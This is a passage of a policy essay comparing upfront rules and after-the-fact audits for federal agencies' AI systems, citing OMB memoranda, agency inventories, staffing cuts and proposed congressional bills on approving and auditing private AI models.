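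The best argument for lighter rules is that a form filled in before a deadline may protect nobody. Justice's repeated answers support this, as does VA's rapid update if VA only described what it was already doing. But the same evidence does not favour waiting for audits. An auditor can at least use VA's entries to decide what to verify, and the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud pilot would have been harder to challenge without OMB's definition. The case for lighter rules is strongest for office assistants, whose mistakes are usually easy to reverse, and weakest for tools such as Hurricane Score, which could affect the conditions imposed on a person for years.

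Brookings argues that the public is unlikely to trust the government's assurances about AI without binding requirements in statute. A statute would also last longer than a memorandum, because a new president could not withdraw it. M-24-10 lasted about a year, which is too short for an agency to plan, buy and test a large system under one set of rules.

But the inventory requirement is already in statute, and the Small Business Administration ignored it for years. A law that only copied M-25-21 would probably lead to the same late updates and convenient classifications. Homeland Security's July update shows why the law should also let someone outside the programme stop a system that has not passed its tests, and require agencies to publish a reason whenever they move a system out of the high-impact category.

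Inspectors general and GAO in effect support combining upfront requirements with audits, since they audit agencies and then recommend better requirements. The Small Business Administration's inspector general also argued that spending on technology is more likely to succeed if an agency governs its AI properly. The evidence fits the combined approach best, because the deadline produced records and some withdrawals across many agencies at once, and auditors found errors that agencies had not admitted.

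Combining upfront requirements with audits is more expensive, and both depend on staff. Langevin points out that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025 and that the government cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. Inspectors general lost staff over the same period. Audits are supposed to catch what upfront requirements miss, and vice versa, but a shortage of people who understand AI weakens both. An agency with one overworked expert might protect the public better by testing its three most dangerous systems properly than by completing forms for thirty.

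### The same choice for private developers

Congress is debating a similar question about the companies that build AI. Rojas, the Agriculture Department manager who said agencies could no longer keep a human in the loop, still wants the country to regulate AI as it did railways and nuclear power. He said he "kind of" disagreed with what he saw as the administration's policy of giving AI companies free rein.

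Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is a stronger upfront requirement than M-25-21, because someone outside the organisation would decide whether to allow the launch. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could examine a model during development instead of waiting for a request from Congress. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

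The liability provision would give the government a threat that auditors of federal agencies lack, because a company can lose its own money in court. But as in Shavell's model, that threat would be a weaker deterrent if a disaster could cost more than the company was worth, which is a reason to require approval as well.
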